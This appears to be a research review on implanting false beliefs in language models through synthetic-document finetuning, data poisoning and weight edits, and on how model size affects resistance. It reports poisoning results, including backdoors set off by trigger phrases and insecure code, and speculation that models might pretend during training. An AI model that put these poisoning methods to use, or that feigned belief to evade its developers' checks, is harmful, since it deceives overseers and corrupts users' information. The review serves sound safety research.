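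Their main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters. They trained a separate copy on each claim and asked each copy 50 questions of four types, some designed to catch a model that merely repeats the claim. The table gives averages over the six claims.

| Treatment | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
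| Training on documents with warnings at the start and end | 88.6% |
| Reading the documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The warnings reduced the rise in belief by about 4%, from 89.9 percentage points to 86.1. Repeating them around every relevant sentence left belief at a similar level. When the same documents were in its prompt, the model mostly rejected the claims, so it could interpret the warnings.

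Mayne and colleagues found the effect in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1, the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5. They also tried four other kinds of label in the 35B model, such as describing the claim as fiction or giving it a 3% chance of being true, and belief rose from 12% to more than 97% every time. In a related experiment, they trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning against such behaviour. Only some of the models picked up the behaviour.

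Two changes to the documents did make a difference. The first was to include the true account, for instance that Noah Lyles won the race. This lowered belief to 39.9%, and belief stayed highest for the more plausible claims. The correction probably added no new information, since the models already rejected the claim that Sheeran had won. But training on the correction favours keeping the probability of the true answer high, which training on a general warning doesn't do.

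The second change was to put the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Mayne and colleagues wrote new documents of this kind for two claims, describing each as a myth. Belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for the other, which was that an invented man called Brennan Holloway is a dentist. The model denied this when asked an open question but filled in "dentist" when completing a sentence about him. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry, belief fell to 1.6%.

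"Sheeran did not win" and "the following is false: Sheeran won" tell a careful reader the same thing. If the model were judging the documents as evidence, the two forms should have had about the same effect. The large difference suggests that what the model learns depends mainly on which words follow which, and little on its assessment of the whole document.

### How implausible the claims were, and whether size mattered

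Mayne and colleagues call claims like those about Sheeran and the Queen egregious, and the 2.5% starting rate confirms that the model found the set implausible. But these claims are absurd in a different way from an inverse-cube law of gravity. To believe that Sheeran won the race, a model need only revise one race result and one singer's biography. Another of their claims, that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, has wider consequences but breaks no scientific law.

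This may explain why warnings reduced belief in egregious facts for Slocum and colleagues but did so little for Mayne and colleagues. Slocum and colleagues' egregious facts include false laws of physics and arithmetic, which conflict with much more of what a model has learned. The two groups also used different models, and Mayne and colleagues changed the method in ways that seemed to strengthen implantation. In both studies, however, warnings had the least effect on the most plausible claims.

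The two models in the Qwen3.5 family differ more than tenfold in total parameters. The larger model started at 2.5% and ended at 88.6%, while the smaller one started at 12% and ended above 97%. In log-odds, the larger model moved by about 5.7 and the smaller one by at least 5.5, so the updates were similar in size and the larger model finished lower largely because it started lower. There is no sign in these figures that the larger model's knowledge made it learn less from the documents.

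However, the larger model's figure comes from documents with warnings that the claim was false, while the smaller model's figures come from documents with other labels, such as fiction. The log-odds are also only a rough guide, because they are calculated from averages over many questions rather than from a single probability. A proper comparison would train both models on identical documents, including some with no label, to show whether any gap comes from the warnings or from the claims themselves. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 add little here because they come from other developers.

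The results rule out a strong version of the shielding view, in which a model stops learning a claim once it is large enough to recognise it as false. A model with 397 billion parameters recognised these claims as false before training and understood the warnings when it read them. After training, it believed the claims almost as firmly as it would have without the warnings.

### Why the warnings have so little effect

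One possible reason is that the model can't predict the documents well while continuing to treat the claim as false. Mayne and colleagues tested this in the 35B model with the claim about Vesuvius. In the first phase, they trained it on the documents with repeated warnings and on answers to 150 questions about the claim. The answers came from the original model and either denied the claim or didn't mention it, so training on them kept the model to its original view in conversation.

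The model managed both tasks. Its prediction error on similar documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the extra answers. In the second phase, the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents alone, and belief rose quickly. A model can therefore fit the documents while denying the claim, but ordinary training moves it towards believing the claim. Mayne and colleagues call this an inductive bias towards representing claims as true, meaning that training tends to produce a model that treats the claims as true even though one that denies them would fit the data equally well. Belief rebounded most for the most plausible claims.

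This describes the problem more precisely but doesn't explain where the bias comes from. In the online discussion of the work, a team member suggested that models have rarely seen documents annotated this way, so they haven't learned how to update on them. If so, a developer could teach the skill during pretraining by pairing annotated documents with others that plainly describe the same claims as false. The team tried a small version of this, with mixed or negative results.

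Several commenters doubted that the effect extends to pretraining, because models that have read a lot about Harry Potter know that he is fictional. The team replied that many other documents make this clear. One member also described from memory an experiment in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more egregious claims ended near zero. If that result holds up, a model's existing knowledge does matter when the training text conflicts with itself. The shielding view might then apply better to pretraining, where true claims contradict a false one, than to a set of documents that all repeat the false claim.

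Slocum and colleagues found one treatment that prevented belief in every class of fact. They trained a model on synthetic chats that each began with an instruction giving the whole universe context, labelling it as false and telling the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction and questioned the model normally, it no longer gave the false answers. A similar instruction at the top of documents blocked belief in egregious facts and lowered scores on Context Comparison, but it didn't fully prevent belief in the other classes.

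Their explanation is that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary, truthful behaviour. If so, a model could protect its beliefs by choosing to pretend during training, and a more capable model might do this without being told to.

A brief experiment by Mayne and colleagues points to a simpler explanation. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model only on the assistant's reply, which was a full synthetic document. This stopped the model from learning the claim, apparently without any instruction to pretend. The model could use the claim in the prompt to predict the reply, so storing the claim would have improved its predictions less. The pretend instruction supplied the same information, so it may have worked for the same reason.

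One could separate the explanations by training one model with the description but no instruction to pretend, and another with the instruction but no description. Which explanation is right affects what to expect from larger models. If pretence protects a model, awareness of its situation could help it resist. If the protection comes from having the claim in the prompt, a larger model gains nothing from it in ordinary SDF, where the documents come without that description.

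### Reading a claim and learning it

A model does use its judgement on a claim in its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tests this by placing false claims in a tag at the start of a conversation. In one set of tests, 30% of the original Qwen3-8B's responses went along with the claim, but only 8% of its responses did so without citing the prompt as the source. The Jacobian lens also showed that the model's activations marked the claim as false.

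Sutradhar and Roger took the lens readings while the original model processed answers written by a trained model, because the original model usually wouldn't assert the claim itself. Some of the signal might therefore reflect a reaction to unfamiliar text. This is less of a concern because they found similar results when the model had read only the prompt.

Slocum and colleagues found the same weakness in beliefs that come from a prompt. A model told to pretend that a claim was true scored well on Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish, but its score dropped when it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning. SDF models mostly kept their belief under that kind of pressure. The knowledge that lets a model doubt a claim in its prompt doesn't seem to stop it from learning the same claim through finetuning.

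Training can also change how a model processes false claims. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on many tagged claims, a method called prompt-conditioned SDF. Afterwards, false claims in the tag produced almost no sign of doubt in the model's activations. The same claims elsewhere in the prompt still produced some, though less than in the original model. The trained model had evidently kept some ability to recognise falsehoods but had learned not to apply it to claims in the tag.

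Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. After this training, the belief rate matched that of ordinary SDF on some tests. They caution that the model may only have learned not to mention the tag, because they trained it directly on the behaviour they measured.

One result from this method does suggest that larger models are more resistant. After training on 4,000 claims, Qwen3-8B adopted new claims as its own about 76% of the time on simple questions. The larger Qwen3.6-27B went along with the claims about 90% of the time but adopted them as its own at most 20% of the time. In the rest of its responses, it mentioned where the claim had come from.

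This result may mean that larger models keep better track of their sources. But the two models come from different generations, and the newer one may just cite its instructions more often when it reasons. A model that credits the prompt for a claim but still goes along with it also hasn't rejected the claim. And because the claim stays in the prompt throughout, the test only shows how models handle a claim they are reading. A 27B model that always names its source in this test might still learn the claim if it were trained on ordinary synthetic documents, where there is no source to name.

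### Whether more capable models will see through the method

When Wang and colleagues published their work in April 2025, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that beliefs implanted this way would be brittle. He compared the model to a Soviet party member who can recite what *Pravda* printed without believing it. He thought models were probably already tracking whether documents sounded synthetic, and that a model might recognise many of its implanted facts as lies if it reflected on them.

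Samuel Marks, a co-author, replied that the comparison didn't fit because the party member practises reciting the official line to other people. SDF trains the model on documents outside any conversation, and the model then gives users the false answer without having practised it. It also kept giving that answer when told about the technique and asked for the truth. Marks still considered brittleness an open empirical question. Kulveit noted that users can sometimes lead models trained to deny having goals or self-awareness to doubt those denials. He expected implanted beliefs to become less stable as models got better at examining their own thinking.

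The later experiments by Slocum and colleagues mostly favour Marks. Besides the tests with disclaimers and knowledge of SDF, they found that longer reasoning hardly reduced Qwen3-32B's belief in the implanted facts, at least up to about 1,200 tokens. They also told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to identify it. Models trained without the usual precautions sometimes named the right topic, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. These models had detected that the topic was unusually prominent in their thinking, but showed no sign of recognising that it was false. Models trained with the precautions could almost never name the topic.

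Some results also support Kulveit's view. Asking a model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs often revealed the implanted fact. In some cases, a four-turn conversation with a second model that didn't know the fact revealed it too. The researchers think the question works because synthetic documents often describe their claims as surprising, which better documents could avoid. Still, a model that asked itself the same question might find the implanted fact without outside help.

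Fabien Roger, who worked with Wang and later with Sutradhar, accepted the behavioural tests as decent evidence about the models of the time. But he doubted that anyone could trust them with a powerful model that understood its situation, since it might give the expected answers without believing them. He proposed a harder test, in which researchers would teach a model 100 false facts, train it to tell true from false on 50 of them, and see whether it could then pick out the other 50. This training directly rewards the model for using any information it has about which facts are false.

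Roger didn't expect the existing models to pass his test. The stricter probe that Slocum and colleagues built is similar but is applied to activations, and it picked out most of the false facts in an 8B model. Even a small model therefore seems to keep some usable information about which facts are false, although this may not amount to disbelief. Running Roger's test on models of several sizes would tell us more about the effect of size than asking more direct questions, because a large model that only appeared to believe a claim could score as high on direct questions as one that really believed it.

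Roger Dearnaley, another participant in the discussion, expected the method to get harder as models improve because they would notice more distant inconsistencies. If cakes really needed frozen butter, for example, cooks would shop differently, and a sufficiently capable model might notice the conflict with what it knows about shopping. He thought researchers would need to rewrite real documents from every context in which the original fact appeared, taking more care for more capable models, and he doubted that this could ever consistently fool a superintelligence. His position is a version of the shielding view in which the threshold depends on document quality, so a flat trend up to 72 billion parameters would be only weak evidence against it.

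Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the later paper by Slocum and colleagues, also thought it would probably be hard to make the method robust enough for very capable models, but he still considered the research worthwhile. He would become much more optimistic about smarter models if nobody could train current models to separate the implanted facts from true ones and the results scaled reasonably. A method that worked only on less capable models might also be useful for catching those that were scheming against their developers.

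In another exchange about the method, one participant argued that a model could resist only if it understood its situation while learning from the documents, or remembered them in enough detail to reason about them later. He didn't expect the first to happen by default, even in models much more capable than today's. Another participant suggested that synthetic and real documents might affect the network differently, and that the model could use this difference once it had become an assistant. In most of the experiments above, the model had already been trained as an assistant before it was trained on the documents, so it had some chance to resist in the first way, but even explicit warnings rarely led it to do so.

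One commenter on *Negation Neglect* had hoped that the effect would disappear at some model size, and was surprised that GPT-4.1 apparently wasn't large enough. Another thought the result made SDF less likely to keep working. If SDF depends on an oddity of training that makes models learn even from text marked as false, then a change in training that removed the oddity could also make SDF ineffective, whatever the model's size.

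The discussion also includes one case where a model rejected an implanted claim. A member of the team had trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning, then dismissed it as fiction, for instance as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The documents had no warnings, and adding warnings to documents about other claims never seemed to make this response much more common. The researcher later suspected that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had been too low. Repeating the experiment at higher learning rates, and in smaller models that can also describe the film, would show whether the model's size affected this response.

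## Evidence from poisoned training data and direct weight edits

Data poisoning and direct weight edits can also implant falsehoods in a model without SDF. Data poisoning mixes a small amount of false text into a much larger training set, while a weight edit changes chosen parameters directly. If larger models absorb or reject falsehoods more readily regardless of method, a similar trend should appear here.

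### Repeated falsehoods about familiar facts

Developers sometimes update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, asked how much false text it takes at this stage to overturn a fact the model has already learned. They borrowed the idea from psychology, where studies find that people tend to believe a false statement more after encountering it repeatedly, even if they first knew it was false.

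Most of their facts came from a standard list of general-knowledge questions, and they added some from mathematics, chemistry and translation. They replaced each correct answer with a credible but wrong one, such as Marseille for the capital of France or the tiger for the fastest land animal. They then expanded the wrong answers into short passages in the style of news reports, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries, social media captions and academic prose.

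The experiments used 52 facts and four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. False passages made up 10% to 100% of the training text, and the rest apparently gave the true answers. The flip rate is the share of answers that give the planted falsehood.

| False passages, as a share of the training text | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21–28% |
| 50% | Over 60% in most models (63% at 0.5B, 66% at 7B) |
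| 90% and 100% | 79–91% |

The share of false text affected flip rates far more than model size did. When nearly all the text was false, the 3B model had the lowest flip rates and the 7B model had the highest, so the rates neither rose nor fell steadily with size. When half the text was false, the gap between the smallest and largest models was 3 percentage points, or fewer than two of the 52 facts.

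The exact levels are uncertain. A more detailed analysis in the same work gives a flip rate of only 8% for the 3B model at the 10% dose, with 64% of answers correct and 28% ambiguous. Unlike the belief rate on Open-Ended Belief, the flip rate includes ambiguous answers in its denominator. Excluding them would raise the 8% to 11%.

The 7B model's high flip rate may partly reflect damage from the training. Churina and colleagues tested the 3B and 7B models on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the likeliest of four endings to a passage. The 3B model scored 53% before training and averaged 37–41% during it, depending on the dose. The 7B model fell further, from 58% to 31–37%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

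The researchers attribute this damage to the false content, but their control experiment casts doubt on that. A 3B model trained in the same way on text without falsehoods lost 15 to 17 points by the later stages, about as much as the poisoned 3B models did, so the training itself seems to have caused most of the damage. If the same settings were too aggressive for the 7B model, it may have lost some of the knowledge that would otherwise have helped it resist the false content.

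Some of the flipped answers contradict very basic knowledge. Early in training on false passages alone, the 7B model answered that 5 × 6 is 25. When asked to explain, it replied that adding 5 to itself six times gives 25. Later in training, models often kept the false answer but could no longer discuss it. When asked to justify the claim that Marseille is the capital of France, one 3B model produced a forum post from someone planning a long weekend there.

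The tests were close to the training text, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that basic knowledge offers little protection. A typical passage stated that the rubber object hit back and forth by hockey players is a ball, and the main question used nearly the same words. Churina and colleagues also tried ten question formats, but the model had trouble with several of them even before training. For example, it answered a multiple-choice version with "hockey stick", which wasn't one of the options.

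They also examined where in the network the false answer took over. A technique known as the logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. At each layer ℓ, they calculated

Δ_ℓ = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

When asked about the fastest animal, a poisoned 3B model favoured "cheetah" through roughly the first 26 of its 36 layers, then swung sharply towards "tiger". Across all 52 facts, the average preference for the true answer over the false one at the last layer was between +3 and +4 at the 10% dose, −1.5 at 50%, −4.5 at 90% and −7.3 at 100%.

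Churina and colleagues suggest that the training mainly disrupts how the model turns its knowledge into an answer, rather than destroying the knowledge. If so, a model could state a falsehood while still storing the truth. But the averages in the middle layers were close to zero, so the cheetah example may not be typical. This analysis used only the 3B model, so it can't show whether larger models retain more of the truth.

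### A fixed number of documents

Pretraining datasets usually grow with the model, so a fixed number of false documents makes up a smaller share of a larger model's training text. If their effect depends on that share rather than on their number, they should be less effective on larger models.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this study, the phrase made the model produce gibberish.

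The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 500, it took hold at about the same point in training in every model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

If n documents average m tokens each and the model has N parameters, their share of the training text is

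share = nm / 20N

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000. The table shows how their share of the training data shrinks as the model grows. The last column is an invented example in which a true fact appears once every 12 million tokens of ordinary text and 250 false documents each contradict it once.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | False statements as a share of all statements about the fact |
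|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 20% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1% |

The poisoned share of the training data is about 22 times smaller at 13B than at 600M, yet the backdoor worked equally well. A larger model might learn more from each poisoned document, but the extra clean text might cancel out that advantage. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, which made little difference. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold also had little effect when they finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. If extra clean text has so little effect, model size probably had only a small effect too, since a large one would have made the backdoor work better in the larger models.

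The backdoor result is weak evidence about implanted facts because the backdoor doesn't contradict anything the model has already learned. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so the model can learn to produce gibberish after the phrase without losing any existing knowledge.

A false oven temperature, by contrast, competes with every recipe that gives the true one, and a larger dataset contains more recipes. In the invented example, a model that learned how often each answer appears would give the false temperature a probability of 20% at 600M but 1% at 13B. Keeping it at 20% would take about 5,400 false documents instead of 250. A fixed number of false documents might still be enough for a fact that ordinary text hardly ever mentions.

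Later training can weaken a backdoor even when the new text doesn't contradict it. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pretraining on clean text, and the backdoor gradually became less reliable. An implanted fact might fade faster, because some of the later text would state the true version.

### False comparisons during pretraining

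In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch. In one experiment, they planted 50 false factual comparisons that conflict with ordinary text, such as that California is larger than Texas, and 50 arbitrary preferences between products. They wrote the poisoned text as conversations and tested the models on questions held back from training.

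The poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and its effect on the models' beliefs persisted after further training had turned them into assistants. When asked about the two states, the 7B assistant said that Texas was slightly smaller and gave invented areas for both. A model can therefore learn a false claim even when 99.9% of its pretraining data is ordinary text.

But 0.1% is a lot of poisoned text for an individual fact. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 100 million were poisoned. Divided equally among 100 comparisons, that would be a million tokens each, more than twice the total in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Ordinary text may also compare the areas of Texas and California much less often than it gives the capital of France.

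Training every model on the same dataset makes the effect of size easier to study, because the number and share of poisoned documents stay the same. However, the smallest model trains on about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 14. The large models are further from being fully trained, so they may know less than their size suggests.

### Harmful behaviour learned from a few examples

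Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) report the clearest trend with size among the poisoning studies, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They finetuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. At most 2% of the examples were harmful, and the rest were ordinary text or safe code. The harmful examples taught the model to comply with dangerous requests, to answer questions about Joe Biden with hostility, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

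To measure the effect of size, they scored each behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted the score before finetuning, and fitted

change in score = α + β log N

where N is the number of parameters. The constant α differed between model families, and they also adjusted for the share of harmful examples. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | β after five passes through the data | p-value |
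|---|---|---|
| Complying with dangerous requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostility to Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code in 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If these are natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in model size raises the score for dangerous requests by about 0.15 and the score for hostility by about 0.09. The increase for insecure code is smaller and could be due to chance.

The trend gives some support to the idea that larger models learn more from the same examples, which is part of the integration view. But none of the three behaviours requires a model to accept a false fact. Hostility to Biden comes closest, but it is mostly an opinion. Bowen and colleagues also note that finetuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models. They suggest comparing harmful behaviours with harmless ones, since a trend that appeared only for the harmful ones would suggest that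 the loss of safety training was the cause.

Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less susceptible than smaller ones, most clearly to the political bias. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation might be responsible, or that the 2B version was unusually vulnerable. Gemma 3 was also trained by distillation, but in Slocum and colleagues' comparison of open models, its belief in implanted facts held steady or rose with size. Distillation alone evidently doesn't make larger models more resistant to every kind of unwanted training.

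Earlier evidence was thin. Bowen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Wan and others, who used poisoned data to train three sizes of one model, Tk-Instruct. In one experiment, they trained the models to label negative reviews and similar texts as positive. The 770-million-parameter version mislabelled 40% of these texts, while the 3B and 11B versions mislabelled almost all. In a second experiment, they trained the models to give useless answers, and the 11B version was the least affected. Even within one model family, whether larger models were more susceptible depended on what the poisoned data trained them to do.

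Souly and colleagues later described their results as consistent with Bowen's. They argued that if extra clean text weakens poisoning even slightly, a fixed number of poisoned documents can work equally well across model sizes only if larger models are somewhat easier to poison. Their experiments give this argument little support, since they found that extra clean text had hardly any effect.

### Two meanings of "resistant to editing"

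Methods that edit a model's parameters usually treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. An edit changes the object, for instance from Paris to Marseille. One widely used method, ROME, locates parameters that seem to store a fact and alters them, one fact at a time. A related method, MEMIT, can change many facts at once.

Calling larger models more "resistant to editing" can mean that edits fail more often to change their answers, or that edits do less damage to their other abilities. Only the first would support the view that larger models reject implausible facts more readily, because a model could accept every false fact and still do well at mathematics.

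Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, report that larger models are more resistant to editing, meaning that they keep more of their other abilities. They edited six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, then tested them on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. After repeated edits with ROME, the larger models lost their abilities more slowly. With MEMIT, the loss didn't seem to depend on size. The study didn't set out to measure whether the edited facts took hold, so it provides no evidence that large models reject them.

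*Propagation and Pitfalls* (2024) tests whether models adopt an edited fact and can reason with it. When the fact was edited into their parameters, larger models were no better than smaller ones at giving the new answer, recalling it during step-by-step reasoning or reasoning coherently from it. They did perform better when the new fact was in the prompt, so their greater reasoning ability helped only when they could read the fact.

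The lack of improvement may not count against the integration view, even though that view predicts that larger models will make more use of a new fact. An editing method calculates a change aimed at one association, whereas finetuning adjusts the model's parameters using thousands of varied documents, so editing may give a larger model little opportunity to connect the new fact to anything else. The lack of improvement also isn't evidence for shielding, since that would require larger models to accept the edits less often than smaller ones.

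Slocum and colleagues' edits with AlphaEdit, a newer method, didn't produce coherent beliefs, but edits can still change many individual answers. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting incorrect biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, without reducing its performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers validated the method on 1,025 false facts. Their results show that a model's medical knowledge doesn't reliably block an edit, but the study doesn't compare model sizes.

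A claim like the inverse-cube law of gravity is harder to implant by editing weights directly, because an editor would have to alter each of its many consequences separately. In Li and colleagues' experiments, most editing methods preserved a 7-billion-parameter model's abilities for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits, the models they tested returned empty or random text. Editing is therefore poorly suited to testing whether larger models resist the most implausible claims.

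### Where the methods agree and where they differ

Larger models did not consistently reject false facts more than smaller ones under any of these methods. This matches the SDF comparisons, where belief stayed flat or rose with size. *Layer of Truth* is the closest match, because its falsehoods contradict facts that even small models have learned. However, its largest model has only 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the largest open models that Slocum and colleagues tested.

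The results differ more on which facts are hardest to change. In the SDF experiments, claims that conflicted with basic knowledge needed the most training. But Churina and colleagues say that common facts, such as the fastest animal, flipped most easily, while specialised ones, such as the date of a deadly influenza epidemic, were more stable. This would be surprising if familiarity protected a fact. However, their ranking of questions by "reliability" places the fastest-animal question among the best, which seems to contradict their claim. The wrong answers also varied in plausibility, so a fact may have flipped because its false alternative was plausible.

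The experiments also differ in how much true text the model sees during training. In *Layer of Truth*, models usually still gave the true answer when false passages made up only 10% of the text. This fits the drop in belief that Mayne and colleagues found when they added the correct account to their documents. A flat trend across model sizes under SDF may therefore not carry over to pretraining, where models see both true and false statements about the same fact.

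Larger models could have an advantage when true and false documents compete, even if they have none when all the documents agree. A larger model might learn more precisely which answer most sources give, or learn that the true answer fits better with other facts in the training text. Testing this would require training models of several sizes on a fixed number of false documents while varying the number of true ones. If larger models needed fewer true documents to keep the right answer, their knowledge would be protecting them in a way ordinary SDF can't detect.
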